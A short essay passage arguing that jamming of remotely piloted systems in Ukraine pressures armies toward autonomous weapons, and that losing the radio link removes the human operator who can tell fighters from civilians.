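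Jamming also creates pressure to remove the operator. War on the Rocks cites the disruption of remotely piloted systems in Ukraine as a reason for AI-enabled weapons. If an enemy can jam every robot that needs a radio link, an army will be tempted to buy one that can keep fighting without it. That may be reasonable for a gun that shoots at drones over an empty field. But when a robot is watching a road used by both fighters and farmers, losing the link removes the operator, who is the only part of the system known to be able to tell them apart.
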